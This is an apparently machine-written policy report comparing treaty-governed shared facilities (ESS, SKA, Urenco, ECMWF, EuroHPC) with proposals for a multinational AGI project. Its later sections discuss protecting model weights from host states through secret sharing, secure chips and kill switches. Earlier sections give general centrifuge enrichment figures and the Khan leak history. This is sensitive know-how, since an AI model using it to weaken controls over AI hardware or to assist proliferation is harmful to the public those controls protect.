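Britain kept its vote at ESS after Brexit but lost some standing under EU law. The Council of the European Union's *ERIC Regulation Amendment 2013* (2013) requires any change to the statutes of an ERIC hosted by an EU state to be agreed by most of the EU states that belong to it, and Britain no longer counts among them. This matters little in practice at ESS, because its own statutes require a unanimous vote for such a change, so Britain can still block one. The British government also accepts that an EU court decides its disputes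 with ESS, although ending that court's authority over Britain was one of the aims of Brexit.

Britain joined the SKA Observatory "in our own right", according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2019). Leaving the EU did not affect its membership.

### The two facilities in 2026

ESS is not yet fully operational, according to *The ESS Case* (Baioni, 2026). The first three of 15 instruments are ready for commissioning or use, including BIFROST, which a Norwegian institute helped to build (IFE, 2026). ESS originally planned to begin normal operation this year and eventually have 22 instruments. In June 2024, *European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2024) forecast early experiments in 2026 and 2027 and a regular programme for visiting scientists in 2027 or 2028. The Copenhagen centre, now at the Technical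 University of Denmark, expects about five petabytes of data a year at first and 11 or more later.

Both SKA telescopes are still under construction. The Australian one produced its first image in March 2025 with 1,024 antennas, less than 1% of the planned number. France joined SKAO in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory*.

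If Australia closed its site, the dishes in South Africa could keep observing but could not replace Australia's low-frequency antennas. Denmark has less power over ESS than Sweden does. ESS could rent computers elsewhere and rebuild the Copenhagen centre's services, at some cost and delay, but it could not run experiments without the neutron source in Lund.

| | SKA Observatory | European Spallation Source |
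|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, with a separate agreement for each host | EU regulation, Commission decision and statutes |
| Speed of creation | Almost nine years after the site decision (2012 to 2021) | Six years after the site decision (2009 to 2015) |
| Immunity | For official activities, premises and archives | None |
| Governing law | The convention and SKAO's own rules internally; host law on site, subject to the treaties | EU law, then Swedish law, then the statutes internally; Danish law for staff and computers in Copenhagen |
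| What each host could stop | Australia: low-frequency observations. South Africa: higher-frequency observations. Britain: work at the headquarters | Sweden: the neutron source, and with it all experiments. Denmark: data and software services, until ESS replaced them |

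## How do three governments control uranium enrichment through Urenco?

A treaty puts a committee of three governments above Urenco, which enriches uranium at plants in four countries. Any one of these governments can stop the company from exporting uranium, building a plant or changing its owners. Urenco itself has none of the immunities of CERN or the SKA Observatory, so people can sue it and inspectors can enter its plants.

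### Why enrichment is sensitive

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily in a reactor, and most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3.5% to 5%. A *gas centrifuge* is a cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them and passes the richer gas from one to the next.

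The same machines can enrich uranium to the 90% or so used in bombs. Reaching 5% takes roughly four-fifths of the work needed to reach 90%. The industry measures this work in *separative work units* (SWU), and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Urenco plans a new hall at Almelo that would provide about 750,000 SWU a year from 2030, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. In theory, that hall could make material for 150 bombs a year.

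### What the Treaty of Almelo requires

A British minister told parliament in December 1969 that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each worked on the centrifuge for years before agreeing to collaborate (Hansard, 1969). The three countries signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971. The text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

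The three governments undertook to set up joint companies in which each country, or firms it nominated, could take an equal part. Above these companies they placed a *Joint Committee* with one representative per government. The committee decides everything by unanimous vote, and the companies must carry out its directives. Its agreement is necessary for:

- sending information about the process outside the three countries, or licensing others to use it
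- exporting equipment or materials produced under the collaboration, which include enriched uranium
- setting up the joint companies and changing who takes part in them
- choosing the sites of major plants

Other articles restrict the governments themselves:

- **Exclusivity.** No government may use the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration. Before starting a new commercial research programme, it must offer the work to the joint companies, which have four months to accept.
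- **Secrecy.** The three countries share a system for classifying information, but each enforces it on its own territory.
- **Peaceful use.** The governments must not let the technology help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons.
- **Safeguards.** Inspectors and accounting rules check that nobody diverts the uranium. The treaty relies on existing systems for this, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

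A dispute goes to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and finally to arbitration, unless a government objects on security grounds. Since July 1981 any party has been able to leave on one year's notice, but the entry *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, records no withdrawal. A government that left would still be bound by the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards until the parties agreed on replacements.

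### Plants and owners in 2026

The British, Dutch and German companies merged into Urenco Ltd in 1993. It has its head office in London and comes under English company law. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares through holding companies. The German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third equally, according to Urenco.

| Plant | Work under way, according to Urenco's half-year results |
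|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | New centrifuge hall built |
| Gronau, Germany | First new centrifuges installed in an existing plant |
| Capenhurst, Britain | Two plants refitted to run longer; a plant for more highly enriched fuel in design |
| New Mexico, United States | Expansion due for completion in 2027; another plant to add nearly 50% to capacity |

Urenco's nine-member board makes business decisions by majority. Each of the three shareholders appoints two directors, and the others are the chairman, the chief executive and the finance director. The British and Dutch governments together own two-thirds of the company but appoint only four directors, so they need a fifth vote for a majority. The German government owns no shares, and its influence comes from German law and its seat on the Joint Committee.

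Dutch ministers described these arrangements in written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2020). The finance ministry manages the Dutch shares, while the economics ministry sits on the Joint Committee, which usually meets twice a year. Members of parliament asked whether the Netherlands had left its veto unused when Urenco sent depleted uranium to Russia. The ministers replied that the committee's discussions and votes were confidential, so Dutch voters cannot find out how their government uses its veto.

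### How Khan got the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to the technology through a subcontractor. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam firm that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in the collaboration. FDO's parent group, VMF, was one of UCN's founding shareholders. The British energy minister Norman Lamont told parliament that Khan stayed at FDO for about three years and spent a short period at Almelo as a translator (Hansard, 1979).

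Under the three countries' security rules, a citizen of a fourth country could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Nobody asked the committee about Khan or told it when he returned to Pakistan in 1975. The treaty also required the Dutch to report the apparent breach, but they did so only long afterwards.

FDO had received warnings from one of its own employees. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer, said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry reconstructed what happened next in the Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021):

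- In 1975 Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report his suspicions about a foreign colleague.
- In September 1976, after Khan had left, Veerman gave the parent company's managers a detailed account. An officer of the Dutch security service was present.
- In mid-1977 he showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material.
- That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work. He lost his job in July 1978.

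The Dutch authority for whistleblowers later concluded that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports.

The Dutch security service heard a detailed warning in September 1976, but the Joint Committee got its first report in June 1979, after Britain had asked about allegations in the press. The delay probably helped Pakistan. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, argued that without it British officials might have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters, which can control the speed of centrifuges. Britain did not restrict exports of the relevant types until November 1978. Pakistan was also buying parts in the Netherlands. A Dutch firm supplied 6,200 steel tubes in 1976 without an export licence, according to a student's article summarised in an American embassy cable from the National Security Archive.

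According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a secret 1979 Dutch report concluded that Khan had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including an advanced design called the 4M. The version parliament received in 1980 did not mention the 4M. The government published the original in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

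In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for stealing nuclear secrets, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors. Dawn reported that in 2004 he admitted passing secrets to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The Joint Committee decided in 1979 that its security rules were adequate in principle but that the three countries had to apply them more thoroughly. It strengthened monitoring and asked each country's security authorities for regular reports. The national governments remained responsible for applying the rules, so Britain and Germany still depended on the Netherlands to check who worked for Dutch subcontractors.

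### The dispute over fuel for Brazil

Urenco had a contract to supply fuel for two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It planned to reprocess the used fuel, which would yield plutonium, another material used in bombs. The Dutch government wanted stricter rules on storing the plutonium than Britain and West Germany did.

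In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted a compromise in which Brazil would store the plutonium under an IAEA scheme, if one existed by then, or otherwise under special arrangements with the three governments. Brazil agreed in January 1978, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*.

The Dutch parliament rejected the compromise. It approved an expansion of the Almelo plant but demanded that Brazil agree to firmer storage rules by 1981. It also wanted any new customer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

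Under the treaty, the Netherlands could have vetoed the exports to Brazil, including those from the British plant. But the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) judged that the Dutch had little leverage, because their partners were willing to supply Brazil without them. The partners had already pressed the Dutch hard to expand Almelo, and could have claimed enormous damages if parliament had refused. Some West German businessmen hoped it would refuse, which would give them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau. The CIA expected the partners to move towards supplying Brazil on their own, even at the risk of destroying the consortium.

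To go ahead without Dutch consent, Britain and Germany would have had to break the treaty, because no party could give notice before July 1981 and leaving took another year. The Dutch veto was therefore legally strong. But if the Dutch had used it and their partners had ignored it, the Netherlands would also have lost its influence over all their later exports. Britain had the same veto but did not want to use it. When a member of parliament asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would block the sale, he said there was "no need for a veto", according to Hansard (1978).

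The dispute ended on 1 September 1978, when the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes in Brasília. The text is in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, under the title *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). The notes kept the compromise on plutonium that Brazil had accepted in January. Brazil needed West Germany's consent to re-export the material, but only had to send the Netherlands copies of the relevant notices.

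The Dutch ambassador added a statement on how the notes should work. It said that if no IAEA scheme existed two years before Brazil was due to reprocess the fuel, the four governments would work together on their own, and that one of the two schemes would be ready in time. This was firmer than the January text, but the Dutch parliament had wanted a settlement by 1981. The exchange of notes did not need parliament's approval.

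By February 1979 the three governments had agreed to create a German Urenco company and build a plant at Gronau, according to Hansard (1979). Germany would then have its own plant, and the Dutch parliament could not delay its expansion. The Netherlands kept its vote on exports.

### Why the owners could not sell

All of Urenco's owners considered selling in 2013. E.ON and RWE were reconsidering their nuclear investments because Germany had decided to give up nuclear power. The British government announced in April that it wanted to sell because it no longer saw a need to be a shareholder. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that until then every shareholder had been a government-owned body or company from one of the three treaty countries.

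The Dutch government was more reluctant to sell. Together with Britain it controlled two-thirds of the shares, and it did not want to become a minority owner among private investors. In May 2013 it told parliament that it intended to sell too, but only if new rules protected the public interest in nuclear safety, secure supplies and preventing the spread of weapons.

The three governments spent more than three years working out those rules. By October 2016 they had agreed on a Dutch bill, but on 13 October E.ON and RWE rejected it. They wanted to list their Urenco shares on a stock exchange, which the proposed rules did not allow. The Dutch government dropped the bill, and in 2020 the finance minister said that a sale was no longer under consideration.

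Two private companies that together held a third of the shares had defeated a plan that all three governments supported. The treaty gives each government a veto over changes in ownership but does not let the governments impose a sale. The episode also showed how much the Dutch government relied on owning shares. Ministers described laws and treaties as its main protection and the shares as a final safeguard, but they would not sell the shares until something could replace them.

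### How the plant in New Mexico keeps its technology secret

Urenco needed a new treaty to build in the United States, so Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Washington with the US government in 1992. The treaty was meant to let a joint venture there use the European enrichment process, according to the text in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), from the German campaign site umweltFAIRaendern.

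The Treaty of Almelo treats sharing information, granting a licence and exporting equipment as separate decisions. The three governments could therefore send finished centrifuges to the plant in New Mexico without giving the United States, which hosts it, the right or the knowledge to make them. Under this arrangement, which the industry calls a *black box*, the plant's operator can run the centrifuges without knowing how to build them. Some planners of AI projects hope to protect model weights from a data centre's host in a similar way.

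The arrangement seems to have worked so far. When the United States wanted new highly enriched uranium for military use, it gave the American company BWXT a contract for a separate pilot plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). But the rule depends on the host's cooperation. If American officials seized the Urenco plant, they could take a centrifuge apart, though they would probably lose the supplier's help in keeping the others running.

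Urenco may supply uranium to the United States only for "peaceful non-explosive purposes". But Dutch members of parliament quoted a magazine report that the partner governments did not think this ruled out fuel for making tritium. Tritium is an ingredient of American nuclear weapons, and the United States produces it in a civilian reactor.

France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 and in force from July 2006. The French company Areva wanted to replace an old enrichment plant that used a different process, so it became half-owner of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges. Areva's successor, Orano, now holds that half, and Urenco owns the other. A committee of four governments supervises the arrangement. France had to promise that plants on its territory using the technology would not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons.

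The **Treaty of Paris**, signed in 2011 by those four governments and the United States, allowed Areva to build an American plant with ETC centrifuges as well. Two years later construction had not begun.

### Germany's nuclear exit and the demand for non-Russian fuel

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, but Gronau stayed open and now makes fuel for reactors abroad. In October 2026 Urenco commissioned a uranium oxide store there under a licence from 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *German uranium oxide storage facility commissioned* (2026). E.ON and RWE, which no longer run any reactors, still own a third of Urenco between them.

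Russia is one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium, and many Western power companies have looked for other suppliers since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Urenco's orders rose from 21.3 billion euros at the end of 2025 to 27.3 billion six months later, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). The company also attributes new orders to electricity demand from data centres and AI. It plans to add 4.6 million SWU of capacity by 2036.

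Britain has paid for part of this growth. In 2024 it gave Urenco £196 million towards a plant at Capenhurst for fuel enriched to nearly 20%, which some new reactor designs need. Only Russia sells such fuel commercially, according to the UK government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use*. Britain also guaranteed a loan so that Urenco could supply Ukraine, as part of £210 million in support announced in the government's *UK powers up Ukraine with £210 million nuclear fuel deal*.

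These investments make a sale less likely than in 2013, since Britain now has its own reasons to want influence over the company. The American expansion will also put more of Urenco's equipment in a country with no seat on the Joint Committee.

### Britain's request for military fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has relied on the United States for this uranium since 1962. The request raises the question of how far the treaty limits Urenco to peaceful work.

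The treaty bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine reactors. It bans only commercial use of the centrifuge outside the collaboration, so Britain could build a separate military plant, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials considers more practical than using Capenhurst. The panel found nothing in either treaty that would let the partners stop Britain from building one. They could still use their votes as ETC shareholders to refuse it centrifuges, but that would be an internal company decision, and the public might learn little about it.

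The Dutch government has not objected to the British plan. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence when the partners founded the company, and that Urenco had to cooperate. The minister added that the plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The German government had not commented publicly by July, when the panel published its analysis.

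### Did shared control restrain the partners or spread the secret?

Some evidence suggests that the treaty has worked as a restraint. Without it, West Germany could have supplied Brazil on any terms the two countries agreed. Dutch objections delayed the agreement for months and led to a slightly firmer promise on plutonium. In the 2010s, no government sold its shares to the highest bidder. The United States has hosted a large centrifuge plant for years without receiving the designs.

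The treaty restrains Germany and the Netherlands more than Britain, because the strictest rules on peaceful use apply to states without nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable way to stop new countries from getting the bomb, but it gives the other two partners little say over British military plans.

The main argument against shared control is the Khan affair, which mattered much more than the wording of the Brazilian notes. Khan's knowledge helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and he then passed secrets to other countries. It is less clear that sharing caused the leak, because the Netherlands had its own centrifuge programme before 1970 and a Dutch subcontractor could have hired Khan without any treaty.

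The collaboration probably made the leak worse, though. It brought more designs and more firms into the project, and documents in three languages needed translators. Each government trusted the others to vet people it could not check itself. Britain could veto the sale of a single centrifuge to Pakistan, but it had no say when FDO hired Khan and did not know that he had access to the designs.

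## Where would proposed multinational AI projects put their computers?

Most plans for a multinational AI project would spread its data centres over several countries, but they differ on which countries and how much each should host. A host would have on its soil the project's specialised chips, or *compute*, and its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

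In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, which reminded other governments of their dependence on American AI. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

### Plans with and without the United States

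*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, contains the plan with the most exact numbers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note models the project on Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

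Nine countries would found this "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the compute would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The American half is meant to persuade the United States to join, and electricity is also generally cheaper there. However, the draft treaty attached to the note puts the second half in "a Founding Member country or countries". Read literally, this would let the United States host all the compute, because it is a founding member.

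*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with researchers and chips but too few of either to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities rather than one for each member, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. It could rent foreign computers at first but should keep this to a minimum, since a foreign provider could cut off access or tamper with the models.

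The article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* explains why a few sites might be enough. Training a model has a high fixed cost no matter how many people use it, so countries save money by sharing that cost. The cost of answering users' questions grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for that within its own borders.

Some members would therefore pay for core facilities in other countries, as most of CERN's members do. Agreeing on the hosts could be difficult, since EU states already compete over where AI compute will go, according to Brookings.

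Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that a company develop AGI under the law of one host country, probably the United States. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares. A significant part of the company's data centres would be abroad, as far as security allowed, to make it harder for the host to expropriate the company. If the American government broke its promises to shareholders, other governments could seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort. Bostrom does not specify what percentage of the data centres would be abroad or which countries would host them.

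Bostrom prefers a company to a new international organization partly because treaties take years and a multinational staff makes secrets harder to keep. Secrecy would be hardest in a project open to almost every country, and easier in Forethought's plan, where five of the nine founding countries already share intelligence.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) proposes a project with the EU, Canada and Australia as core members. It would choose sites mainly by electricity supply. The data centres could use renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, nuclear power in France and Finland, and strong grid connections in Germany's former industrial zones. Some would go elsewhere to satisfy finance ministries, which want investment at home. The project would also have offices in several cities, so that it did not depend too much on one jurisdiction.

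### How many chips the sites would need

Leicht estimates that such a project would need about 3 million advanced chips over four years and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The chips and buildings would account for $275 to $300 billion of the $500 billion total cost. Leicht warns that these figures could be far off, but they are close to what one large American developer already plans to build.

Europe's largest planned sites are much smaller. The EU is inviting bids for seven "gigafactories", four with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*.

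| Site or project | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Jupiter supercomputer, Germany (operating) | 24,000 |
| Noetra cluster, Japan (planned) | about 27,500 |
| Seven EU gigafactories together (planned) | 220,000 to 600,000 |
| Leicht's estimate for a frontier project | about 3,000,000 |

The comparison is rough because the chips are of different types, but the project would need the equivalent of thirty gigafactories of the largest size. The EU will choose the winning bids in early 2027 and builders will then have 18 months, so none of the seven gigafactories is likely to open before mid-2028. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips.

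They also thought that pooled computing capacity from Europe and elsewhere would probably be enough for frontier models over the next few years, although keeping up would require much more investment. They projected that the leading computing cluster of 2028 would cost about 20.6 billion dollars. The gigafactories' total budget of 30 billion euros would cover that, but it must pay for seven separate sites.

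Leicht argues that low cost estimates count only the final training run, omitting the experiments before it and the AI agents that now do much of a developer's work. Recent spending supports this: Anthropic alone pays a competitor 1.25 billion dollars a month, or 15 billion a year, to rent one cluster. Abecassis and colleagues noted that Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, several times their own projection.

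The first joint European laboratory will start far below this scale. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. It has just over 1 billion euros to begin with and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The plan to pool public capacity suggests that the laboratory will at first use computers its members already have, in whatever countries those are.

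Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, which is one argument for building quickly. But several experts doubt that a frontier project is the best use of the money. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would cost so much. Brookings recommends AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have useful data and expertise. Leicht set out the full price partly to show what sovereignty would require, and does not expect governments to pay it.

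Choosing sites outside the United States would not remove American influence. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, will have its cluster in Japan but plans to use chips from the American company Nvidia, so it is still exposed to American export rules.

### Training one model in several countries

A project whose sites are far apart can avoid much of the difficulty by giving each site a separate job. One site could train the main model while others run experiments or handle users' requests. Training a single model across several sites is harder because the sites have to keep exchanging results.

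In the usual method, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites combine their changes so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each site has to send about 2 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange, two sites would lose the following share of their time:

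| Speed of the link | Time per exchange | Time lost, exchange after every step | Time lost, exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 94% | 14% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 62% | 1.6% |

Exchanging less often saves a lot of time, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold and still reached similar quality with models of up to a few billion weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents, but frontier models are much larger.

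Google also trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, across several data centres, combining the changes to the model at every step. It could do this because it controlled both the sites and the network between them. A treaty organization would have to rent or build comparable links between countries. Abecassis and colleagues accept that distributed computing can work but expect concentrated sites to keep performing slightly better.

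Spreading the hardware might be worth a slower model, but this way of training also puts a full copy of the weights in every host country. Abecassis and colleagues give the example of a collaboration between France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on *federated learning*, in which computers in different countries train a shared model without sending each other their data. This protects each country's data, but in its usual form every participant still receives the model.

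The alternative is to split the model itself, so that no host has all of it. Data must then pass through every site in turn. Suppose half the model is in Frankfurt and half is in Sydney, about 16,500 kilometres away. A signal in optical fibre takes roughly 0.16 seconds to make the round trip. The model produces its answer one short piece of text at a time, so if each piece needed one round trip, an answer of 1,000 pieces would require at least 160 seconds of transit time. The computers could serve other users meanwhile, but each user would have a long wait.

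### Who could outvote whom

The Forethought plan uses voting rules as well as location to limit the largest host's power. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone.

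Major decisions include releasing the weights and deploying a model. On these, the main text of Forethought's note is stricter than its draft treaty.

| Subject | Main text | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | More than half the votes | More than half the votes |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Two-thirds of votes |
| Unlocking the weights | Two-thirds of founders | No provision |
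| Kill switches | Leaders of all founding members have access | No provision |

Under the main text, a major decision needs the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four can block it. Under the draft treaty, the United States needs only another 14.7% of the votes, which it could get from non-founders even if the other eight founders all objected.

The treaty might let the United States make major decisions alone. Companies can own up to 23% of the project but cannot vote. If they bought all 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. This is probably an oversight, since the note gives the United States 52% of the votes, but the negotiators of a real treaty would have to correct it.

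### How to split a key between nine governments

The main text proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that no one can use the weights unless at least six of the nine founders agree. One standard way to do this is to encrypt the weights with a single key and divide that key among the founders by *secret sharing*.

In a simple case, any two of three countries can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step, then gives each country one of the next three heights (11, 15 and 19). Two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find where it starts. One country alone cannot, because lines with many different starting points pass through its point.

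For six countries out of nine, the line becomes a curve:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The numbers a₁ to a₅ are random, and country 1 receives f(1), country 2 receives f(2), and so on. Six points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so five countries together learn nothing about the key. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States, so the others could unlock the weights without American consent. The United States would need five partners.

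### Why the building still matters

A split key protects weights in storage, but to answer a question, a chip has to multiply numbers by the weights, which normally requires them in readable form. Calculating with encrypted weights is possible in principle but would take enormously more computation for a large model. Once six founders had unlocked the weights, a readable copy would be inside chips in the host's building for as long as the model ran. If the host copied it, the host would still have that copy after a later vote to lock the weights again.

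Some AI chips have a secure mode that makes it harder to copy a model's weights. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip's protected area, where the data centre's staff should not be able to read them. Before the founders release the decryption key, the chip sends them a signed statement of what software it is running. The founders have to trust the company that made the chip, because its signature makes the statement credible. If that company is Nvidia, they are relying on a firm under American law to protect the weights from the American government.

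The other countries also have to trust that the host cannot break into the chips. A government that controls the building can remove chips, take them to a laboratory and work on them for months. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". Abecassis and colleagues say their advice against foreign compute could change if better hardware security made physical access less useful.

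Urenco's black-boxed centrifuges in New Mexico are harder for the host country to copy than an AI model's weights would be. An American official who took a centrifuge apart would still have to work out how to manufacture thousands more, whereas one who extracted the weights could run the model immediately on other chips.

### Kill switches

Forethought wants kill switches in case the United States takes over the data centres after the project has built AGI. Bostrom suggests a more specific version, in which disabling the hardware remotely would require an order signed by a set number of authorised parties.

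The simplest off switch sends the chips an order to stop, which a host could block by cutting the network cable. A better design requires the chips to receive new permission every day, so cutting the cable would stop them within a day. A host that could alter the chips might get around this as well.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to a shutdown. If one is enough, the leader of any founding country could stop every data centre in the project, or threaten to do so during an unrelated trade dispute. A hacker who stole one country's credentials could do the same. If six have to agree, the United States and three allies could block a shutdown, because only five founders would remain. A threshold of three or four would avoid both extremes. At any threshold, though, a switch can stop only the chips that contain it, so the model could keep running if the host had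 already copied the weights to computers without the switch.

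## Which law could govern an AI developer with data centres in several countries?

Governments already share computers located in one another's territory for weather forecasting, scientific research and backups of state records. The treaties and contracts governing these computers cover much of what an AI developer would need, but none deals with a single computation running in several countries at once.

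### A weather centre with three hosts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an international organization with around 500 staff, according to Physics World. It has its headquarters in Reading, England, its supercomputers in Bologna, Italy, and offices in Bonn, Germany.

The data centre left Reading because it had no room to keep growing there, as the centre's Council noted in a resolution (ECMWF (2017)). Britain had offered other sites in 2015, but the Council found them technically and financially inadequate, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell’Accordo tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (2017). Italy then won a competition against Britain, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg.

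Brexit explains only ECMWF's offices in Bonn. According to ECMWF's announcement, it does a lot of work for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and had to move that work to a place that met the EU's funding rules. Its ordinary forecasting could stay in Britain because the centre is not an EU body. Britain is paying for a new headquarters in Reading, due in 2027 (ECMWF, 2026).

| Site | Agreement with the host | What the host provides |
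|---|---|---|
| Reading | Britain, 1977 | Rent-free buildings |
| Bologna | Italy, 2017 | Free buildings and 4 million euros a year |
| Bonn | Germany, 2022 | A rent-free campus, with running costs for the first five years |

As at the European Space Agency, a common protocol applies in every member state, and each host agreement adds local details. The centre's web page *Convention and Protocol* explains its immunity by the principle that no member's laws should take precedence over the others'. Several of the rules would suit an AI developer:

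- **Data.** The German agreement protects documents, recordings and other media, and all the information in them, whoever owns them (ECMWF's *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2024)). German police therefore could not copy a disk without consent.
- **Equipment.** Goods that the centre strictly needs for its official work are exempt from import and export restrictions in all member states, under ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004).
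- **Electricity.** If the supply in Bonn fails, the centre gets the same priority as the highest federal authorities there.

In return, the centre must respect German law and cooperate with police and labour inspectors. To inspect the Reading site, British officials must send the Director a request with reasons, and the Director decides whether to admit them (ECMWF's *Headquarters Agreement* (1997)). Every member state may still take security precautions. Neither Britain nor Germany can end its host agreement alone unless it leaves the organization. Their consent is therefore more secure than that of CERN's hosts, who need only give two years' notice.

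An ECMWF scientist in Reading can run a program on the centre's computers in Bologna. The protocol and the British and German agreements have no rule on which country's law covers such a program. ECMWF has had little need for one, since its immunity is much the same in Reading and Bologna and weather forecasts are not dangerous. Few people work beside the computers, too, because the Council limited the staff in Bologna to 20.

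### EuroHPC's shared supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body that buys supercomputers with EU and national money. Under a 2021 EU regulation, it owns the largest machines outright and shares ownership of medium-sized ones with the countries that help pay for them. Countries outside the EU can take part, but the machines must be located in an EU member state.

EuroHPC contracts with a *hosting entity*, such as a national computing centre, to operate each supercomputer on its behalf. EU law governs the contract, and the law of the hosting entity's country fills any gaps, much as Swedish law does for the European Spallation Source. The Court of Justice of the EU decides disputes about the contract.

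The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's draft *Hosting Agreement* (2022) was for a machine partly funded by Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro. The operator must keep the machine as separate as possible from its own national computers, and report incidents to EuroHPC and the users without delay. EuroHPC may inspect the data centre before accepting the site. The EU's share of computing time matches its share of the cost, up to 35%, and the participating states divide the rest among themselves.

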